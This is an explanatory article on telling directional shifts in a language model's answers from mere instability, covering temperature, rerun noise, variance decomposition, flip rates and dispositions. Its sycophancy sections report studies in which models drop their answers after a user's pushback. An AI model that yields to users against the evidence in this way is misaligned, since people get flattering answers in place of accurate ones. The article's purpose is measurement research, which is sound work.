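# Whether prompt changes shift a language model's dispositions or only make its answers unstable

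## Why the same model gives different answers to the same question

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. The text a user sends is called the prompt. The model's answer depends partly on features of the prompt that have little to do with the question. It may change if the user rewords the question, reorders the options or mentions which answer they hope for. Researchers call such a controlled change a perturbation, and they have measured its effects on factual answers, moral advice, political opinions and decisions about whether to help with a request.

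Changing a prompt can affect a model's answers in two ways. In a directional shift, the average answer moves the same way across many wordings of the same kind of prompt change. In destabilization, the answers vary more widely, but their average moves little or not at all. The two patterns support different conclusions about whether the model had a settled leaning before the change. Whether such a leaning should be called a preference is a separate dispute.

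A shift in a model's dispositions is hard to distinguish from instability in its answers. Suppose a tester asks a model to choose between A and B ten times, and it chooses A nine times. The tester then reframes the question and asks it ten more times, and the model chooses A six times. These results fit three explanations. The reframing may have pushed the model toward B. It may instead have weakened whatever preference the model had, moving its answers toward an even split. In that case, a question on which the model used to choose B nine times in ten would also move toward an even split, which a push toward B would not cause. Or the drop may come from a particular phrase, and disappear once the tester writes the same reframing in other words.

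### Sampling and temperature

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a numerical score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token. That token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that nothing in the scoring is random under controlled conditions. The randomness comes from the decoder, which in ordinary use draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

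A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading token. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay the same throughout, and only the temperature changes:

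| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

Sampling temperature affects how clearly a model's answers show the strength of its leaning. Suppose a model answers A or B and gives A a probability of 60% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to about 69%, and at 0 the model should produce A on every run. A tester who works only at temperature 0 therefore cannot tell a narrow lean from an overwhelming one, and a prompt change that moves A from 51% to 49% will look like a complete reversal.

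Higher temperatures cause the opposite problem, sampling variance, in which answers differ between runs of an identical prompt. In the example above, even if the true rate of A were 75% under both framings, the number of A answers would differ by three or more about one time in five with only ten runs per framing.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

A model's answers to the same question often vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make them repeatable. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

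*LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process many people's requests together in batches of varying size, and that the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. The company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent results (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

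According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the rounding differences are tiny and change the chosen token only where the top two scores are close. Disagreement between runs at temperature 0 therefore suggests a near-tie somewhere in the answer, though the tie may have been between two ways of starting a sentence and unrelated to the verdict. One changed token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the same rounding also shifts the probabilities, so it may affect answers at higher temperatures too.

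Testers are losing the ability to set temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. LiteLLM, which makes software for a similar purpose, advises users to leave temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it.

Running an unchanged prompt several times and counting how often the answer changes gives the noise floor. A prompt edit has a detectable effect only if answers change more often than that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the noise floor for four models that assigned blame in 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. When the same prompt was rerun, the models' verdicts changed in 4–13% of cases. After small edits to the text of a dispute, the verdict differed from the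 original in 7.5% of cases, and most of those changes could be rerun noise. When the dispute was retold from a different point of view, the verdict differed in 24.3% of cases, which is more than rerun noise could explain.

### What a perturbation can change

A changed answer counts against a model only if the prompt change gave it no good reason to answer differently. A useful standard is how a sensible person would respond to the same change.

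| What changes | Example | Should a sensible respondent be unmoved? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | A typo, an extra space, a synonym | Yes |
| Answer format and order | Options A and B trade places; free text replaces multiple choice | Yes, as to which side to take |
| Point of view | "I left early" becomes "the guest left early" | Mostly, since the events are the same |
| Social cue | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Mostly, since unnamed people's opinions are weak evidence |
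| Added evidence | "They've done this kind of thing before" | No |
| Role or task setting | The question comes up while the model is writing a news article | It depends on the question and the role |

Whether a changed question is still the same question is easiest to judge when only the surface wording changes, at least for exam questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a perturbation as preserving meaning if it doesn't change the correct answer or remove anything needed to find it. Moral and political questions have no answer key, so researchers rely on human readers instead. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 of their altered disputes. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

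The cases in the middle of the table are harder to classify. A careful reader might discount a first-person account a little, because it comes from an interested party, but take a third-person account at face value. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models similarly use the narrator's perspective as a cue to the social situation behind the story. Evidence and social pressure are also hard to separate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva class as persuasion cues both the claim that the other party has "done this kind of thing before" and the narrator's admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way". Both sentences report facts about past conduct that a human judge could reasonably weigh, so a verdict that changes after either one is poor evidence that the model's answers are unstable.

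Changes of role or task need the most careful interpretation. If a prompt tells a model to play a defence lawyer and its answer changes, it is simply following instructions. For that reason, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, assign no character and vary only the task. Their models choose between the same two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. A model that ranks countries by life expectancy should give the same ranking in an essay and in a video script. But which country has "better vibes" is a matter of taste, so a writer might reasonably adapt the answer to the audience. Trhlik and colleagues point out that earlier checks on models' preferences mostly tested paraphrases, option order and similar changes of form, which leaves open whether preferences that withstand those changes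 also withstand a change of task.

### Four behaviours

Most of the evidence on shifts and instability concerns four kinds of behaviour.

Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user regardless of whether the user is right. A tester might ask "What is the capital of Australia?" and then repeat the question after saying "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." The added sentence is a social cue, and the answer should still be Canberra.

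A moral judgment is a verdict on who is at fault or what someone ought to do. A typical prompt is "I left my sister's wedding early because her friends were mocking me. Am I at fault?" A point-of-view perturbation would change this to "A guest left her sister's wedding early because the bride's friends were mocking her. Is the guest at fault?"

Refusal means declining a request, usually for safety reasons. The plain version of a prompt might be "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" and the perturbed version "I'm a school caretaker writing a safety notice. Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" The second version gives a harmless reason for asking, so it would be reasonable for a model to help more readily with it, but refusing only that version would be hard to justify.

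Value elicitation means asking a model for opinions, rankings or trade-offs to infer what values its answers express. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked models for their "opinion" on propositions such as "the rich are too highly taxed", and then for their "view" on the same ones.

### How the question arose

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label, the separator after it, or whether options were marked with Roman numerals or letters. Across 53 tasks, with ten layouts sampled for each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap they reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer,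 Shi and colleagues (2023) studied questions without a correct answer. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, using three question templates with the two possible actions in either order, and sampled answers to each of the six forms repeatedly. This let them separate a model's uncertainty under one wording from its inconsistency between wordings. Some small OpenAI models were confident under each wording but inconsistent between wordings, so a steady answer to one prompt was little evidence of how those models would answer the same question worded differently.

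Röttger and colleagues found both unstable answers and a consistent shift when they gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, at temperature 0. Across ten near-identical paraphrases, Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's chart. When the researchers replaced multiple choice with free writing, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, and never from disagreement to agreement. They concluded that researchers should limit claims about a model's values to a particular setting rather than make global ones.

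All of these studies tested models that are now several generations old, and later work disagrees about how much of the problem persists. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of it came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across twelve prompt templates under the usual scoring. When a second model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Individual answers were less stable than these averages, since in the same study's human check, correctness stayed the same under all twelve templates for only 73% of questions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), published a month later, reports that changing only the separator between worked examples in a prompt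 can still shift accuracy by 30 points.

Newer commercial models are also affected. Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging perturbation of each kind and averaged the loss of accuracy over six multiple-choice tests. Typos and similar word-level damage lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. For some models, perturbations accounted for up to half of the variance in whether an answer was right. Romanou and colleagues call this an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from variation between runs of the same prompt.

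## The difference between a shift and a loss of stability

Researchers need to run several wordings of the same question several times each to separate the effect of wording from variation between reruns. To tell whether a perturbation moves answers in one direction, they also need to check how the average answer changes.

### Two kinds of variance

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a tester words it in several ways. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the model answers A to wording *j*, and let μ be the average of *p*ⱼ over all wordings.

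| Quantity | Definition | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Directional shift | Change in μ after a perturbation | The perturbation moves answers toward A, or toward B |
| Prompt variance | Var(*p*ⱼ) | Different wordings give different probabilities of A |
| Sampling variance | Average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) | Runs of the same wording give different answers |

The two variances add up to the total variance of the answers. To see why, pick a wording at random, run it once, and let *Y* be 1 if the model answers A and 0 if it answers B. Because *Y* is always 0 or 1, *Y*² equals *Y*, so the variance of *Y* is μ − μ². Write E for an average over wordings. Subtracting and adding E[*p*ⱼ²] gives

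Var(*Y*) = (μ − E[*p*ⱼ²]) + (E[*p*ⱼ²] − μ²) = E[*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)] + Var(*p*ⱼ)

Statisticians know this as the law of total variance. Three imaginary models, each tested on ten wordings, have the same total variance for different reasons:

| Probability of A | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all ten wordings | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for five wordings, 0.8 for five | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
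| 0 for five wordings, 1 for five | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A tester who ran each wording once would get about five A answers from any of these models. Rerunning a single wording would tell them apart, because the model in the top row would change its answer half the time and the model in the bottom row never would. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for models that judge which of two responses is better.

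Temperature can turn one kind of variance into the other. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to another, at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature exaggerates both leanings:

| Temperature | Probability of A, by wording | Sampling variance | Prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 88% and 12% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
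| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

Feng and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, which judged 40 pairs of responses under 48 wordings of the instructions. Two runs of an identical prompt disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0, their estimate of the prompt component, which is twice the prompt variance for a two-way choice, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A common check, which compares single answers to different wordings, suggested instead that wording mattered less, because agreement rose from 57% to 71%. That check counts disagreement from any source, so the large fall in sampling variance outweighed the smaller rise in prompt variance.

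Prompt variance also depends on which wordings the tester includes. A set that mixes paraphrases with changes of task will usually produce more variance than paraphrases alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Without such a rule, some of the measured variance comes from asking the model different questions.

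### Why a flip rate cannot separate the patterns

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer after a perturbation differs from the answer before it. It ignores direction. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions before and after a change of framing:

| | A before, B after | B before, A after | Flip rate | Net shift toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20 points |
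| Model 2 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 |

The new framing shifted Model 1's answers toward B. Model 2 changed just as many answers, but not toward either option overall, and it might have changed that many without the new framing. If a model answers A with probability 0.9, two runs of an unchanged prompt disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A flip rate of 20% on such questions is barely more than the unchanged prompt would produce.

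Subtracting the noise floor helps, but it can still miss a large shift. If the probability of A is *p* before the perturbation and *q* after it, and the two runs are independent, the flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.5, the flip rate is 0.5 whatever *q* is. A hint that raised the probability of A from 50% to 90% would leave the flip rate at 50%, because the original answers were split evenly between A and B. But the average answer would move by 40 points.

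Conversations need a different noise floor because the model's earlier answer is in its context. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models by replaying a question, the model's answer and a line of pushback from the user, then asking for the answer again. Each replay had a matched control, the same transcript with only the pushback removed. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate in the control.

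The control matters because separate reruns would give the wrong baseline. If a model answers A 90% of the time and ignores its earlier answer, it will switch away from an earlier A in 10% of cases and from an earlier B in 90%. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, every model changed its answer far less often than it would across separate reruns, so using reruns as the baseline would have understated the effect of pushback.

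Even with a good control, a flip rate counts improvements and mistakes together. When a user disputes a model's answer to a sum, it counts as a flip whether the model corrects an error or abandons a correct answer. If a question has a known answer, a tester can separate these cases by recording whether each flip moves toward it. Moral questions have no answer key, so a tester can record only which verdict the model moved toward.

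### Why a shift toward 50% also looks like instability

With two possible answers, the variance depends entirely on the average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this fact to predict the noise in exam scores: if a model is right with probability μ, the variance of a single answer is μ(1 − μ). For one wording, a rise or fall in the probability of A therefore fixes the new sampling variance:

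| Change in the probability of A | Sampling variance before | Sampling variance after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A hint that lowers how often a model gives a particular answer from 90% to 60% makes its answers less repeatable, and a hint that raises the rate above 90% makes them more repeatable. A hint that reverses the verdict, from 90% to 10%, leaves the variance unchanged. So a rise in sampling variance is not separate evidence that the model has lost its leaning, because something pushing against an intact leaning would cause the same rise.

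The formula also implies that, on a single two-way question, the total variance stays the same if μ does, and only its split between prompt variance and sampling variance can change. Wider scatter with no net movement can therefore appear only across several questions. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another, and a perturbation moves both to 50%. The average over the two questions is 50% before and after, but the variance of each rises from 0.09 to 0.25. If a tester's questions all started near 90%, the same loss of stability would look like a 40-point shift toward B.

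Numerical ratings are less restrictive because answers on a ten-point scale can become more spread out while their average stays the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses such ratings and computes one standard deviation over ten random seeds and another over 30 prompt wordings. It measures the variation across wordings at temperature 0, which can exaggerate the effect of wording when two answers are almost equally likely.

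### A model of pushes and leanings

A simple formula helps to separate a push from a loss of decisiveness. It uses the logit of a probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model is

logit *p* = *s* × (stance + *m* × cue)

Here *p* is the probability of answering A. The stance is the model's own leaning, positive toward A and negative toward B. The cue is +1 if the prompt favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. The model's susceptibility, *m*, is how far a cue moves the model along the stance scale. Its decisiveness, *s*, is how sharply its answers switch from B to A as the stance crosses zero.

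*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses this model to study how the form of a yes/no question biases answers. It divides by a width where the formula above multiplies by *s*, so a small width means a decisive model. Huang measures stance separately, through ratings. A strong stance with low decisiveness can produce the same answers as a weak stance with high decisiveness, so some separate measure is needed to tell them apart.

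Decisiveness is easy to confuse with temperature because both rescale the logits when the answer is a single token. Huang ran every model at temperature 1 and still found wide differences in decisiveness, so those differences must come from how each model turns its leaning into an answer.

A cue adds the same amount to every logit, while a loss of decisiveness shrinks every logit toward zero. Consider again a model that answers A nine times in ten before a reframing and six times in ten after it. The change in that question fits either explanation. A second question, on which the model started with the opposite leaning, separates them:

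| Explanation | Question that starts at 90% A | Question that starts at 10% A |
|---|---|---|
| A push toward B | 60% | 2% |
| A loss of decisiveness | 60% | 40% |

The push subtracts about 1.8 from both logits, while the loss of decisiveness multiplies both by about 0.18. If a peculiar phrase caused the drop instead, neither row's pattern would persist once the tester reworded the framing, and the effect would appear as variance across prompts.

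### Saturation

The same push changes a probability much less when the answer is already close to certain. The table gives the effect of adding or subtracting one logit:

| Starting probability of A | After a push toward A | After a push toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

A push toward A adds 23 points when the model already picks A 50% of the time, but only three points when it picks A 95% of the time. Ten or twenty runs would almost certainly miss a three-point change, so a tester who chose only easy questions could conclude that the cue has no effect. Using cues that oppose the model's usual answer helps a little, since there is more room to move, but a push that lowers 50% to 27% lowers 99% only to 97%.

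Saturation also hides sensitivity to wording. Suppose half the wordings of a question push the answer one logit toward A and the other half push it one logit toward B. The prompt variance is then about 0.053 for a question centred on 50% and about 0.003 for one centred on 95%, even though the wordings shift the logits equally in both cases.

An effect near zero can have several causes. Huang distinguishes models whose answers barely change with the form of the question, even on close dilemmas, from models that look steady only because few of the dilemmas were close for them. The susceptibility of some other models remains unresolved because they switch so abruptly between answers that the available dilemmas provide little evidence of it.

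Huang and Zhang show that the measured effect of pressure can depend heavily on the choice of questions. They asked models whether the narrator of each of 240 short moral stories had acted wrongly, sampling 21 answers per story before applying any pressure. The user then stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Across ten models, the effect was about 40 points larger on close stories, where at least four of the 21 answers had differed from the majority, than on stories where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was about 92 points on its ten close stories and 25.5 points over the whole set.

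The logistic model predicts this pattern, but a language model that is truly more susceptible on ambiguous stories would also produce it. Even on stories where all 21 answers agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points. These stories made up most of the set, so they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the stated opinion moved most. An average effect therefore depends on the mix of close and clear cases as well as on the model.

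### Consistent across what?

Calling a shift "consistent" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | What the tester must vary | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The shift is consistent across wordings | The text of the perturbation | One phrase causes the whole effect |
| It is consistent across questions | The questions | A fifth of the questions reverse and the rest stay put |
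| It is consistent across models | The models | One model moves and another does not |

A reported average shift of 20 points could be 20 points on every question, or a complete reversal on one question in five and no change on the rest. Only the uniform shift supports a prediction about a new question. *Hidden Measurement Error* therefore treats questions, wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of variation and allows them to interact, as when the same rewording moves one question toward A and another toward B. Averaged over enough questions, such a rewording can appear to have little effect even though it changes many answers.

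Röttger and colleagues found that free writing shifted both of their models toward disagreement across many questions. Sycophancy is less uniform. Huang and Zhang wrote three lines in which the user states the opposite opinion and three in which the user politely challenges the answer without naming an alternative. The models' sycophancy rankings were similar across the three opinions (average rank correlation 0.82) and across the three challenges (0.88). But a model's rank on an opinion gave almost no information about its rank on a challenge (average correlation −0.01).

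The fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, while a hedged challenge moved it by about five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by about three points in response to the confident opinion and 15 in response to the hedged challenge. Both kinds of pushback moved both models away from their original answers, but the size of the effect varied so much that a single score for "sycophancy" would rank the two models differently depending on which line the tester used.

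### A worked example from exam questions

Brittlebench, the test suite that Romanou and colleagues built, extends the split to many questions at once. Here *Y* is 1 if the model answers correctly. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the chance that it answers question *i* correctly under wording *j*, and let *q*ᵢ be the average of that chance over wordings. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var(*q*ᵢ) + E[Varⱼ(*p*ᵢⱼ)] + E[*p*ᵢⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

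The three terms measure differences in difficulty between questions, sensitivity to wording within a question, and variation between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the third term is zero. It gets one question right under all four of its wordings and another right under two of four. Its average chance of being right is 1 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, and the variance of those averages, 0.0625, is the difficulty term. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the wording term is their average, 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance of 0.1875.

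Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models they tested (those anyone can download and run). The commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, had less total variance, but wording still accounted for more than about 25% of it. The share also depended on the exam. Wording contributed over half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On the other four tests, differences in difficulty contributed more.

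With one run per prompt, the researchers had to assume that the last term was close to zero. That is safe for the open-weight models, because the test compares the probabilities of the answer options directly, without random sampling. But the test takes the most probable option, as setting the temperature to 0 would, so a tiny change in a near-tie can count as a full change from right to wrong. The figure of one half therefore reflects how often wording changes the leading option, and it may include many near-ties. The commercial models had to generate an answer, so some of the wording share may be rerun variation. It is risky to assume that this variation is negligible, because Wang found that when comparing two models, variation between answers to the same question typically exceeded variation due to the choice of questions.

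The share of variance due to wording also combines shifts with scatter. It rises when typos turn right answers wrong, and also when a paraphrase corrects as many answers as it spoils. The published accuracies allow a rough check for Claude Opus 4.5. Its average accuracy over the original wording and 15 perturbations was about 1.4 points below its accuracy on the original. If the perturbations had only turned right answers wrong, the prompt variance could be at most 0.014, because the variance for each question cannot exceed the share of its wordings that produced an error. But the prompt variance is a quarter of the total, or roughly 0.04 for a model that is right about 77% of the time. Unless rerun variation accounts for the difference, the perturbations must also have turned many wrong answers right, and the small drop in average accuracy is the net result of changes in both directions.

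## What would count as a stable disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never touches water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the condition the stimulus and the response the manifestation. A claim about a language model's disposition needs to specify both, because the answer "A" could come from a tendency to favour what A describes, to pick whichever option comes first, or to agree with the user. Only the first tendency would be a preference for A.

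The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. A case settles everything that could affect the outcome, which for a model would include the wording, the order of the options and the random draw. The simplest analysis instead requires the response every time the stimulus occurs, which is too strict for a model that answers A nine times in ten. On Manley and Wasserman's account, a model that answers A in 90% of cases has a stronger disposition than one that does so in 60%. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is extremely hard to say how to count or weight the cases. Testers face the same difficulty, since a tendency that looks strong across paraphrases may look weak once they add changes of task.

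### Dispositions that a test hides

A test can fail to reveal a disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it, so touching the wire would not show that it had been live. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it sturdy the moment anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses, so Lewis counts it as fragile even though it would not break if struck. He calls a disposition "finkish" if the test itself would remove it. To allow for such cases, he asks what would happen if the glass were struck but kept the property that makes it fragile.

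Masking instead leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. An antidote, for example, can stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) compares two ways an irascible man might avoid an outburst. He loses the disposition for a while if he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, but only masks it if he bites his tongue.

A prompt does not ordinarily change a model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute its scores, so it is more likely to mask a leaning than to destroy it. For example, an instruction to give balanced answers could hide a leaning that the model shows without the instruction.

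Handfield and Bird (2007) conclude in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that an object lacks a disposition, rather than having a masked one, if the obstacle to it is inside the object and relatively permanent. In their example, Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, which masks his intolerance. The same enzyme prevents discomfort in Jim, but his own body makes it, so he is not intolerant. By this standard, a one-off instruction to stay neutral may mask a model's leaning, but a model whose training makes it neutral in every setting has no disposition to take sides.

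The verdict also depends on what is being tested. Handfield and Bird point out that a pile of uranium may be disposed to melt down, while the same pile combined with control rods and a working safety mechanism is not. Similarly, a model may lean toward A, while a chatbot that combines the model with a permanent instruction to stay neutral does not.

Without some restriction, an appeal to masking can protect any claim about a model's preferences from contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with defining a glass's fragility as breaking when struck "under standard conditions". The definition is empty if "standard" excludes whatever stops the glass from breaking. A tester who suspects a mask should say in advance what it is, remove it and check whether the model shows the preference again.

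### Belief as a pattern of responses

A single kind of answer may be too narrow a test of a stable disposition. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when thirsty and to feel surprise if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and someone who has only some of them is in between believing and not believing.

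Some departures from the pattern don't count against the belief. If Joe keeps quiet about the beer because he is stingy, he still believes it is there. But if he denies having any, with no motive to lie and no misunderstanding, he probably doesn't realise it is there. Schwitzgebel distinguishes such cases partly by how far the departure is likely to spread. Joe's stinginess affects what he tells guests, but not realising that he has beer would affect much else that he does.

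Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, extends the dispositional account to attitudes such as valuing kindness over intelligence. For a model, preferring A would mean being disposed to choose A, rate it higher, recommend it in free text and give something up for it. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experiences, such as surprise, in the pattern that makes up an attitude, and tests of a model's answers cannot settle whether it has such experiences.

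In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for part of such a pattern. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni used earlier choices to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute, and these estimates predicted 80% of its choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named as most important had the largest estimated influence only 61% of the time. The models chose systematically, but their explanations were less reliable. The weights were estimated separately for each subject, so the result does not show whether a model that puts safety first when choosing drugs also does so when choosing policies.

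### Patterns in human answers

People's answers also depend on how someone asks. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet of a pair often put a higher price on the riskier one. In a pair quoted by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the riskier bet had a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both were worth about $3.90 on average.

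A context-conditioned preference is steady within one kind of task but differs between kinds. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had such a preference. He had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, but he had bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas. If a preference is context-conditioned, answers should vary little within a task and shift in a particular direction between tasks.

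Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, takes such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. Constructed preferences need not be random, as the student's bids show. They should shift toward whatever the question makes prominent.

Other answers may have no opinion behind them. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted their later answers. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. They should vary between occasions, show no lasting lean to either side and have little connection with answers to related questions.

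John Zaller offered a different explanation in 1992, which Ghafouri and colleagues also summarise. People hold many considerations on a political topic, some of which conflict, and answer from those that come to mind. Suppose someone has seven considerations favouring A and three favouring B, and answers from one at random. They will say A 70% of the time. If the question brings three more considerations for B to mind, the figure falls to about 54%. Zaller's account predicts that answers will both scatter and shift in a particular direction, but that people will still lean one way over many answers, which they would not do if they had a non-attitude.

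A version of Converse's test can help tell these apart in a model. The tester asks the model many questions twice, changing the wording and the order of the options the second time, and correlates the two sets of answers. If the model answers A half the time to every question, the expected correlation is zero. If it answers A 90% of the time to half the questions and 10% of the time to the rest, under every wording and order, the expected correlation is 0.64. In the second case, single answers are still partly random, but the model has a clear lean on each question.

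### The ratings that train models

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings or comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the kinds they prefer. They ask whether the ratings express preferences at all. In PRISM, a collection of such ratings, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs (20%).

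Forty-four of those pairs had the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as misreading and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model. The researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by subject matter, on the grounds that people are unlikely to have a view about something like a greeting. Their counts aren't evidence that the two produce different patterns of answers.

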